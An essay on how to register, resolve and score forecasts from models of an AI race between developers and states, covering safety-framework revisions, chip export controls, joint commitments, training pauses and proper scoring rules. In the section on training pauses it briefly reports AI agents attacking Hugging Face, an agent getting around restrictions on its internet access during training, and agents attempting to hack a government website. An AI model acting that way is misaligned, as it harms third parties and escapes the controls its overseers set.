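To get a single probability, the modeller needs a selection rule, an added assumption about which equilibrium firms end up in. One option is to assume that firms keep doing what they were doing when data collection ended. This pulls the forecast towards "no change", the simplest baseline, so the model gets little credit for being right. Alternatively, the modeller can register a racing version and a pacing version of the model, each with its own forecasts and a weight fixed in advance. Without the weights, the modeller could later claim that whichever version did better was the model all along.

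Fudenberg and Koh partly avoid the choice. Under certain conditions, their upper bound on the probability of disaster by each date holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, a broader class in which firms' strategies can depend on everything that has happened so far. Similar bounds on the probability of firms' actions, such as a firm pausing by a certain date, would be more useful for registration. But a bound such as "at most 30%" can't be scored as a single probability.

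### Forecasts with a condition

The 33% in the example is a conditional forecast, since it applies only if A releases something. The condition needs its own deadline. If the window for A's release runs from 1 January to 31 March 2027, B's six months end on 30 September at the latest. If A releases nothing in that window, the forecast is void and gets no score.

A modeller should write down beforehand what to record if a forecast's premise fails. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which tests language models, stated before its third study that the study's premise might fail and that "premise not met" would then be a result. For a race model, such a rule removes the temptation to decide later that a minor update by A counted as a release.

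There are two ways to avoid a void forecast:

- The modeller can forecast the joint event that A releases in the window and B then loosens a commitment. If A has an 80% chance of releasing, the joint probability is 27%. This forecast always resolves, but its score now depends partly on a guess about A's schedule.
- The modeller can add a second forecast for the case in which A doesn't release, for example a 6% chance that B loosens a commitment in the six months after 31 March. One of the two then always resolves. A score on the second one tests the assumed background rate of 1% a month.

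A modeller could also avoid being scored on the boldest forecasts by making them conditional on events that rarely occur. If ten forecasts each depend on a condition with a 30% chance, only three will be scored on average. Publishing the probability of each condition lets readers see in advance how many forecasts are likely to be scored.

A conditional probability also reflects everything that tends to accompany a release, while the model only concerns what the release does to B. If a government drops a testing requirement, A may release sooner and B may loosen its commitments without either reacting to the other. The forecast would then be too low, and the loosening would look like evidence of racing. Forecasters therefore need to record another auxiliary assumption, that nothing else links the two events.

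### What a registration record holds

There seems to be no template for race models, but psychologists and machine-learning researchers have made some that come close. Crüwell and Evans adapted the standard form of the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers deposit their plans, for mathematical models of cognition. They added fields for the exact version of the model, the method of estimating parameters (including priors), robustness checks and contingency plans. Their template is for studies that use a model as a measuring tool, so a race modeller would have to add a comparison with rival models. They also advise using the word "only" often, as in "only these parameters will vary", because a plan that just lists what the researcher will do does not rule out additions. Some earlier registrations of cognitive models on the site described only the general approach.

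Hofman and colleagues split their registration template into two phases. Researchers define the problem, the success measure and the baselines before they train a model, and they describe the finished model before they test it. For a race model, the first filing would hold the events and the scoring rule, and the second would hold the code, the priors and the probabilities. When they tried the template on six PhD students, three said they would respond to a disappointing test result in ways that involved going back to the test data, which the template is meant to prevent. Two of those three had said they saw benefits in registration.

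Applied to the worked example, a complete record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code and version | Archived code, settings, random seed and software environment, with a hash of each |
| Core model | s = 1 − kG, with a floor of 0 |
| Priors | G is 2, 4 or 6 months; k is 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15; all equally likely |
| Auxiliary assumptions | Threshold of 0.75; monthly chances of 10% and 1%; G and k independent; nothing else links A's release to B's framework |
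| Data cut-off | 31 December 2026, with a note of what the modeller already knew about A and B |
| Wording | The event, its dates, the documents that count and the judge |
| Forecast | 33% if A releases by 31 March 2027, void otherwise; also 20% and 51% under the alternative publishing rates |
| Contingency plan | If B withdraws its framework altogether, that counts as loosening |
| Scoring rule | One named rule and one baseline |
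| Stopping rule | The record closes on 30 September 2027, and nobody announces a winner earlier |
| Amendments | Any change that moves a forecast by more than simulation error creates a new model |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tests decision models against the market. Its researchers computed one hash over the plan, settings and analysis code, and the lock on their test data checked that hash. The audit in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) also includes a hash of the container image, which packages the software environment, and its researchers disclosed their earlier contact with the data.

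A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when it was written. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, froze and hashed their protocol on their own machines and acknowledge that it therefore has no third-party timestamp. *What Does a Harness Repair?* has the same weakness. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) suggests public sites such as GitHub, the Open Science Framework and Zenodo for archiving and timestamping. The Open Science Framework and Zenodo are probably safer than GitHub, since Git users can set the dates of their own commits.

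The record has to specify a scoring rule because reasonable measures can rank the same models differently. Lee and colleagues give an example of two models fitted to the same data. One has the better correlation and log-likelihood, while the other has smaller errors on average and scores better on two measures that penalise complexity.

A stopping rule matters for a similar reason. If two models are equally good, so that each has a 50% chance of doing better on any question, a given model has a 38% chance of being ahead after ten questions. But it has a 75% chance of being ahead at some point during those ten questions, so a modeller who could choose when to stop could often declare victory.

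Some researchers doubt that models should be registered while they are still being developed. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) calls a rigid registration useless unless the researcher knows exactly what the model is. Lee and colleagues accept that much modelling is exploratory and suggest keeping a detailed log of it instead. Race models are still changing, but each version can have its own forecasts.

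Crüwell and Evans treat any later addition to a model as exploratory, unless it corrects a technical mistake in the original document. To correct a mistake, they recommend filing an updated version and stating what the researchers have learned about the data in the meantime. Lin and colleagues recorded 44 amendments to their protocol, many in response to results during development, and added one of their three hypotheses after seeing a favourable signal. They disclosed all this, so readers can give that hypothesis less weight.

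A modeller can update a forecast without changing the model. If the frozen code reads a public list of releases each month and recalculates G by a registered rule, the new probabilities still come from the original model, although each needs its own timestamp. But if the modeller raises k after reading the news, the result is a different model.

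## Which actions of developers and states make clear questions?

A question is clear if a clerk who knows nothing about AI could answer it from a named public document. "Will Developer B loosen its safety framework?" is unclear because two careful readers can disagree about whether a new version is looser. The answer must also be uncertain in advance, because an event that everyone expects can't show which model forecasts better.

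Many of the quantities in race models never appear in public documents. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop at which about 20 experts and forecasters turned scenarios of competition and cooperation into questions, each answered by five or six people. One question was how many companies and states would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. An actor counted as being at the forefront if its training run used computing power within a factor of ten of the run that produced transformative AI. This would be hard to check. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, notes that developers often keep such figures secret.

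### Changes to safety frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all updated their safety frameworks in 2025. The question "Will a leading developer revise its framework this year?" would therefore almost certainly resolve Yes, whether or not there is a race. It is more informative to ask whether a revision will loosen or tighten the framework, because all four families of race models imply that a competitor takes fewer precautions when it falls behind.

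But even the direction can be hard to judge. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a heavily rewritten version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes changes in both directions.

| Part of the policy | What changed in February 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Anthropic removed the language that implied it | Weaker |
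| Protecting models from theft by hostile states | Moved from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry | Weaker |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once AI can automate junior research | No longer a commitment | Weaker |
| Safeguards already in place | Kept, and now an explicit commitment whatever competitors do | Same or stronger |
| Reports on overall risk every three to six months | New | Stronger |
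| Matching a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar | New | Stronger |

Two specialists, Williams and Freund, first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's framework but became more positive within weeks, after a closer reading. A judge could therefore resolve the question "Did Anthropic weaken its framework?" either way.

A better question names a specific clause. Anthropic's old policy described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and anyone can check whether a later version still contains those words. However, a company can also weaken a promise without changing the sentence that states it. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower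 its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A question about the main sentence alone would have missed that change, so the resolution criteria should list the exceptions too.

It is harder to establish why a developer revised its policy than what it changed. Anthropic's main justification for its revision was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that its models had reached a threshold. A race modeller might count the first reason as a successful forecast, but companies choose which reasons they publish. The first reason is also about the prospect of falling behind, whereas in the invented model of Developers A and B, B takes fewer precautions only in proportion to how far behind it already is. The revision would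 therefore support racing in general more than it would support that equation.

A modeller can avoid judging motives by making the question conditional on an earlier public event, as in "If no model from Developer X is in the top two on a named public index on 1 January 2027, will X remove any of the listed clauses by 30 June?"

The February revision also suggests a question about imitation. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. "Will any of the eleven remove its pause clause within a year of Anthropic's revision?" would have been a good question to register in February 2026. Evolutionary models, in which players copy whoever does well, imply a higher probability of a yes than an account in which developers pay little attention to each other.

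### Export controls and China's replies

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and both governments have changed course several times since early 2025.

In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within earlier limits. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

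China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, and within weeks the press reported that officials were discouraging companies from buying it. In January 2026, the press reported first that Chinese customs was blocking the H200 and then that Beijing had approved some purchases. In August 2026, according to HotHardware, Nvidia's sales forecast still assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

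A state in an all-out race would probably want every chip it could get, so China's conduct fits somewhat better with a policy of building up its own chip industry. It could also fit a race in which China fears depending on its rival. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether China is racing, but it shows which documents a clerk could use. Of the four main US decisions, only the January rule first became public in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The others first appeared in a company filing, a company statement and a social media post. Much of China's guidance to companies became public only through unnamed sources, so the answer to a question about whether "China restricts the H200" would depend on which reports the judge believed.

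Two questions avoid this problem:

- On 30 June 2027, will the US Export Administration Regulations apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for H200 exports to China? The clerk looks up one phrase in one regulation.
- If the Commerce Department publishes a rule in the Federal Register by 30 June 2027 that restores that presumption, will China's Ministry of Commerce place a new item under export control within the next 60 days? The ministry issues such controls as numbered announcements, as it did for rare earths in October 2025, so the clerk checks a list.

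As in the worked example, the second question needs a companion question covering the 60 days after 30 June, in case the United States publishes no such rule. The comparison matters because China may well announce new controls in any two-month period. These questions do not cover informal pressure on Chinese companies, which may be China's main response.

### Joint commitments

Forecasting platforms have asked about cooperation between developers since 2023. Metaculus (2023) asked whether three or more frontier AI labs would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. The community forecast was about 10% in mid-2025 and 0.5% in early November, and the question resolved No. The term "frontier AI lab" needed a careful definition. On a companion question about how many such labs there would be at the end of 2025, the median forecast was six, with a range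 of roughly five to eight.

Metaculus also ran a pair of conditional forecasts on the joint statement. Fifteen people estimated when artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, would arrive. The forecast was May 2030 with a joint statement and April 2028 without one. The gap of about two years reflects how much forecasters thought restraint would delay artificial general intelligence. No outcome can now test that gap, because Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed a statement when none appeared.

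Another user, RyanBeck (2023), asked in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* how many of those developers would, before 2025, express an intent to abide by the G7's code of conduct. The G7 governments had agreed on this voluntary code for AI developers a few weeks earlier. The answer was one. The phrase "express an intent" makes the question hard to judge, because a company can welcome a code without promising to follow it.

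The most prominent joint commitment since then is the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Even if it had come before the deadline, it would probably not have counted as a commitment to constrain capabilities, because it concerns oversight. But a modeller who had predicted "more cooperation" could have claimed it as a success. A narrower question would be whether each signatory will have published the name of its external auditor by 30 June 2027. This gives six questions, one for each company, although the companies will probably act alike.

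Outside evaluation offers a more direct test of race models. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game implies that restraint is easier to sustain when outsiders report on unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluate its models and safety practices, as UNN reported in *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Forecasters could be asked whether OpenAI will announce a comparable agreement with a named organisation by a set date. A clerk could resolve that question if the criteria specify what access counts.

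Agreements between states are rarer. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's own statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune and Reuters. A question that used only the American name could fail on a technicality, so the criteria should accept any session that both governments confirm in writing. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the two countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. These treaty questions are fairly clear, but they will resolve too late to help anyone choose between race models soon.

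### Pauses in training

Until 2026, the answer to whether a leading developer would pause for safety was apparently always No. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked on Metaculus whether a company would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The question resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Metaculus (2024) then opened a question on whether any of the three would announce, before 2026, that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, ran a copy, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which included the resolution criteria and counted a pause of any length. No such announcement is known from 2025, so the answer was presumably No again.

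On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Fortune). Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026) described this as a halt to major training. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, and a report by Axios described a narrower pause. The company had stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, and had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

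A judge applying the Metaculus wording strictly would say No, because OpenAI had stopped one kind of training and not every run above some size. But nobody specified the size, so a judge could also defend Yes, since a company that holds back its single largest run has paused all runs above a threshold just below it.

In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This statement came closer to the Metaculus wording, and the press described it as a pause in training its latest models. It still isn't clear whether "with tool-use" applies only to inference (running finished models) or also to training. If it applies to training too, OpenAI could have continued some large training runs that didn't use tools.

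On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident was behind the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Smaller internal research continued, according to *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), from the news summary site AiSeek. The Metaculus question described more or less this situation, in which the largest run stops while smaller ones continue. But Amodei wrote in the essay announcing the delay that "stopping or pausing AI development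 is both infeasible and undesirable", and a sceptical judge could call a late start a delay instead of a pause.

Other markets worded the question differently. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on events, wrote its *AIPAUSE* contract to pay if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Another Manifold market, *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, requires a concrete action by a company with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. The table applies each wording to the three pauses as if its deadline had not passed. The verdicts are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

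| Wording | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: all training runs above a certain size | Arguable | Probably yes | Probably yes, if a delayed start is a pause |
| Metaculus, earlier question: because of dangerous capabilities | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Kalshi: any training, development or research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold: a concrete action by a large company | Unclear, since OpenAI has no stock market value | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes |

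The last cell depends on the coincidence that Anthropic went public on 19 November. If it had announced the same delay two weeks earlier, it would have had no market capitalisation either. A race model doesn't predict stock market listings, so a wording like this adds noise to the test.

Kalshi's wording gives the clearest answers, but it is so broad that the result may reveal little about racing. A two-week halt to one project and a year without training would both count. It is also unclear which sources decide the outcome. Kalshi's contract terms name the four companies and the New York Times, but on 3 June 2026 the tracking site ClearMarket listed only the newspaper, in *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* If the newspaper alone counts, the outcome depends partly on what its editors choose to cover. Traders gave the event a 10% chance on that date,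 though they had staked only about $5,000 in total.

### What a deadline does to the evidence

The Metaculus forecast for a pause before 2026 fell from 5% in October 2024 to 4% in January 2025, 2.5% in mid-2025 and 0.1% on 2 November. Much of this decline came from having less time left for an announcement. If the chance of an announcement were the same every month, a 5% forecast with 14 months left would fall to about 4% with eleven and a half months left, about 2% with six, and 0.7% with two, without any news about the developers. The actual forecasts stayed close to this path until mid-2025. Only the last one, well below 0.7%, suggests that forecasters had learned something or had stopped worrying about unlikely events.

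A modeller who updates a registered forecast every month will therefore look increasingly sure of a No, whatever the model's output. A forecast from a date fixed in advance is more useful for comparison with a rival's.

The No is weak evidence. Suppose two accounts started out equally probable, and one gave the pause a 10% chance while the other gave it 2%. A No would lower the first account's probability from 50% to about 48%, whereas a Yes would have raised it to 83%. OpenAI's first pause came seven and a half months after the deadline, so a model that expected pauses to become common during 2026 would have received no credit from this question. Registering the same wording with several deadlines, for example every six months, would have captured the pause. Kalshi's contract leaves the date blank so that the exchange can list it again with a new deadline.

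A deadline also raises the question of when an event happens. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported that on 10 October, traders on Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training before the month ended. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was moving the start of training from November to January, so the market presumably resolved No. But the company could have made that decision in October without telling anyone.

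Polymarket had faced nearly the same problem a few months earlier. Traders had bet more than $80 million on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Frances explains in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that Polymarket proposed resolving the market as No, because nobody could have confirmed the sale before the deadline. Polymarket added a note explaining this after the dispute had begun, and furious traders accused it of changing the rules.

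Race models describe competitors' actions, but most questions can only cover the actions that competitors disclose. Developers may disclose pauses late or not at all, and a race could make them more secretive. The simplest remedy is to count any action taken by the deadline if the developer confirms it within, say, 90 days of that date. This delays the result by three months but keeps the forecast closer to the model.

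### How often questions go wrong

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures on bad questions. Language models drafted 14,073 questions about real events, and automatic checks for quality, ambiguity and duplicates removed all but 1,499, or about one in nine. Other language models resolved these months later.

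An expert forecaster then checked a random sample of 100 resolutions by hand. Three of the questions should have been annulled, and the automated system had made four mistakes, giving two wrong answers and failing to annul two questions. The researchers assumed that every error rate was equally likely beforehand, which adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the count. This gives estimates of 3.9% (4 in 102) for questions that need annulling and 4.9% (5 in 102) for mistaken resolutions. Because the sample was small, the true rates could be about 1% to 8% and about 2% to 10%, respectively. The researchers estimate that Metaculus has historically annulled roughly 8% of its questions.

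Other experts rated 149 of the questions before resolution. The paper lists 122 as accepted, 25 as trivial or uninteresting and 12 as ambiguous or flawed, which adds up to 159. The 122 is almost certainly a misprint for 112, which gives the correct total and matches the printed acceptance rate of 75.2%. The experts thus considered about 8% of the questions ambiguous or flawed, twice the estimated annulment rate, though the two figures come from different samples and a flawed question can still get an answer.

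All three questions that needed annulling had lost their source. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named for the other two never published the figures. A question that relies on a company's next risk report or the text of a voluntary accord could easily lose its source too. Sources also change. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a dispute over an earthquake market, where the US Geological Survey had reported a qualifying earthquake but routinely revises its measurements. Kalshi's contract excludes revisions after expiry. The equivalent for a safety framework would be to use a copy of the document archived at a stated time.

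These rates are probably optimistic for questions about race models, because most of the 1,499 questions concerned subjects with regular official sources, such as regulation, markets, diplomacy and court cases. Few decisions by developers have such sources.

Resolution errors matter most for very unlikely events. In the checked sample, one question in 100 resolved Yes when the answer was No. If a human judge made that mistake at the same rate, a question about a pause with a true probability of 0.1% would be about ten times as likely to resolve Yes by mistake as because of an actual pause. Anyone registering a confident forecast of a rare event should either allow for such errors or use a second judge.

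### How many questions a year

A question is usable here if a clerk could resolve it and informed people would put the probability of a yes between 5% and 95%. The estimates below assume a year as busy as 2026.

| Class | How the estimate is made | Usable questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Two named clauses at each of three leading developers, every six months, plus a few at the other companies | About 15 |
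| Export controls | Three questions on US rules and two on published Chinese measures, every six months | About 10 |
| Joint commitments | Auditors, evaluators and official talks | About 6 |
| Pauses | Four developers, every six months | About 8 |

These add up to 39, and about 36 would remain if questions were annulled at the Metaculus rate. Safety frameworks contribute the most because twelve companies publish one and revise it fairly often. Anthropic, for example, issued four new versions between September 2023 and February 2026.

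A quieter year would supply far fewer usable questions. In 2024 and 2025, well-informed forecasters could have given most questions about pauses and joint commitments a probability below 5%, which leaves perhaps 20 usable ones. A modeller could write more questions by adding clauses, companies or deadlines, but each addition would provide less new evidence.

The count also overstates the evidence because a single event can decide several questions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six AI incidents and safety decisions that companies or researchers announced between 21 July and 28 September 2026. Five involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google, and nobody has confidently attributed the sixth, an attempt by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. If such incidents push several developers to pause around the same time, eight questions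 about pauses may provide little more information than two or three.

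## How are the forecasts scored, and what do forecasting platforms add?

Once a question has an answer, a scoring rule assigns a score to each model's probability. The two most common rules for yes-or-no questions are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, or log score. Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes. Lower scores are better, although some platforms reverse the sign.

- The Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It runs from 0 to 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.
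- The log score is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. It starts at 0 and has no upper limit. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.69.

Both rules are proper, so forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. A more obvious rule, awarding points equal to the probability the forecaster gave the correct answer, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 points on average, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

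Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest at p = q, so the Brier score is proper. The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

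Proper scoring rules guarantee that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will score best in the long run. However, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Every AI race model is imperfect, so the choice of rule can determine which one ranks first.

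### Two models, five questions

Suppose a racing model and a pacing model registered forecasts for the same five events. Everything in the table is invented.

| Event | Racing model | Pacing model | Happened? | Brier: racing | Brier: pacing | Log: racing | Log: pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer B deletes a clause from its safety framework | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
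| Developer A releases a new flagship model | 85% | 60% | Yes | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| A names an external auditor | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| China announces a new export control | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| B delays a training run for safety reasons | 1% | 20% | Yes | 0.98 | 0.64 | 4.61 | 1.61 |
| Average | | | | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 0.67 |

The racing model did better on the first four questions and wins under the Brier score. It loses clearly under the log score because it assigned only a 1% probability to a delay that happened. The penalty for that one forecast was larger than the pacing model's total penalty on all five questions. If the racing model had assigned 7% instead, it would have won under both rules.

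The Brier and log scores also differ when two forecasts are equally far from the truth. If an event has a true probability of 10%, forecasts of 1% and 19% have the same expected Brier score. Their expected log scores are 0.47 and 0.36, and lower is better, so the log score favors the more cautious forecast. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that this holds generally. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which deals with events that are rare in any given place and period, suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. In an AI race, the rare events include pauses and disasters, and the score should penalize a model that gives them almost no chance if they happen. Metaculus uses log scores for a similar reason, because it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

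The difference between two models' log scores also measures how strongly the outcomes favor one model over the other. The racing model's total is 1.86 higher than the pacing model's, and e^1.86 is about 6.4, so the five outcomes were about 6.4 times as probable under the pacing model. This ratio is the Bayes factor. If the two models started at 50% each, the pacing model is now at 86%. The calculation treats the five questions as independent, but real questions about the same few companies rarely are.

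Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, give a more theoretical reason to use this ratio. They require, among other things, that a fair method of ranking two forecasters ignore who the forecasters are and be unlikely to favour the wrong one if the other is right. The ratio is essentially the only method that meets their conditions, but it only ranks forecasters relative to each other. If rain falls on half of all days, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 10%, the ratio will favour the first, although both are wrong.

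With the log score, a single mistake by a judge can do a lot of damage. If a model's forecast is 0.1% and the judge wrongly records a Yes, the model's score for that question is 6.9. The simplest protection is to keep all registered probabilities between, say, 1% and 99%. Capping the score instead would make the rule improper, as Choe and Ramdas point out in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021). If the penalty stopped growing below 1%, a forecaster who believed 0.5% would get a better expected score by reporting 0%.

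### What to fix in advance

The modeller has to specify which moment's forecast is scored. Metaculus uses either a spot score, for the forecast standing at one set time, or an average over the whole period when the question is open. The two are the same for a race model whose forecasts are registered once, but the choice matters if the forecasts are updated monthly under a registered rule.

If a question can resolve early, a forecaster can game an average that covers only the scores up to the resolution. Suppose the question is whether B will pause within a year, and a forecaster says 99% in January and much less later. If B paused early in the year, the forecaster's average would be excellent. If B never paused, the later forecasts would offset most of the penalty for January. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned period and scoring the time after an early resolution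 as zero, which is also its score for not forecasting.

Questions about dates and quantities need another rule. One way is to split them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether B will release a model by June, by July and so on. The continuous ranked probability score does this for every possible date at once:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the event happens by date x, and y is the actual date. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so the formula adds up the Brier scores for all possible deadlines. Suppose a model gives equal probability to B's next release coming in three, six or nine months, and it comes in six. The forecast is 1/3 from month three to month six, when the right answer is 0, and 2/3 from month six to month nine, when the right answer is 1. Each stretch contributes 3 × 1/9, for a total of 0.67 months. A model with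 a single forecast of eight months would score 2.

This rule suits simulations because the modeller can feed in the dates from all the runs directly. If the event may never happen, the modeller can stop the sum at a registered deadline. Metaculus instead takes the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual date. To use that score, the modeller would first need to smooth the simulation's output, since a date that came up in none of the runs would otherwise have a density of zero.

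The judge should remove annulled questions from every model's record, along with forecasts whose condition never came true. Missing forecasts are harder to handle. A model with two firms makes no forecasts about a third, but if modelers may skip questions freely, they can avoid the ones their models would get wrong. The reference page *Scoring Rules* notes that comparing people's Brier scores with the community average, as Good Judgment Open does, encourages them to answer only where they think they know more than the others. For race models, the judge could fill each gap with the baseline forecast, so that skipping a question would neither help nor hurt a model relative to the baseline.

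The baselines themselves need fixing, and there are three obvious ones:

- No change. The event keeps happening as often as it used to. One formula that Choe and Ramdas use for a simple forecaster is (k + 0.5)/(t + 1), where the event has happened in k of t past periods. A developer that has never paused in ten half-years would get a 4.5% chance of pausing in the next.
- Trend. If a developer's releases have been coming closer together, the baseline extends that pattern. It also needs a spread, which the modeller can estimate from how irregular the past gaps were.
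- The platform median. This is the middle forecast of a platform's participants on the day the model registers. It is usually the hardest to beat, since the crowd's combined forecast is better than most of its members'.

Metaculus also compares forecasters with a baseline that gives every possible answer the same probability. This baseline is too easy to beat to be a good test of race models, because someone who gave a 5% probability to every question about a pause would have looked skilled for years without knowing anything about developers.

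The comparison should be the difference between the two scores. Many people use the percentage improvement on the baseline's Brier score, often called a skill score, but *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, points out that it is not proper. Suppose the baseline says 10% and a forecaster believes 20%. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A percentage calculated question by question therefore gives 81 times as much weight to errors when the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3%. Calculating one percentage from the totals over many questions reduces the distortion.

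### Looking at the scores before all the results are in

Results arrive over months, and people will look at them as they come in. A registered stopping rule keeps anyone from claiming success when the results happen to look good, but it also delays any conclusion until scoring ends.

Choe and Ramdas offer an alternative based on betting, which lets researchers draw a conclusion at any time without raising the risk of error. Suppose a sceptic claims that the racing model is no better than the pacing model on average. An opponent starts with $1 and bets against the claim before each result. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the opponent's expected wealth never exceeds $1, no matter when the betting stops, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. Testing the reverse claim as well, while keeping the total risk of error at 5%, raises the threshold to $40.

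In their version, the wealth is exp(λD − ψ(λ)V). D is one model's total lead in score, V measures how erratic the lead has been, λ is the size of the bet, and ψ(λ) is a penalty that grows with the bet. In the five-question example, the racing model leads by 0.077 in total Brier score. For Brier scores, λ must be below 0.5, so the wealth is at most about $1.04. The racing model's win under the Brier score is therefore almost no evidence that it is the better forecaster.

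The same mathematics produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average difference. Choe and Ramdas used it to compare two forecasters on 25,165 baseball games played between 2010 and 2019. Las Vegas betting odds beat the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight by an average of between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in Brier score. The method can detect even a tiny advantage, but only with data from a great many games.

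The method does not assume that the world stays the same, which is useful here because developers' behaviour can change abruptly. It also tests whether one forecaster is better on average, which is more useful than testing whether it is better every time. Choe and Ramdas imagine a forecaster that is much worse than its rival on six days of the week and slightly better on Sundays. A test of the claim that this forecaster is never better would eventually reject the claim, and a careless reader might conclude that this forecaster was the better one overall.

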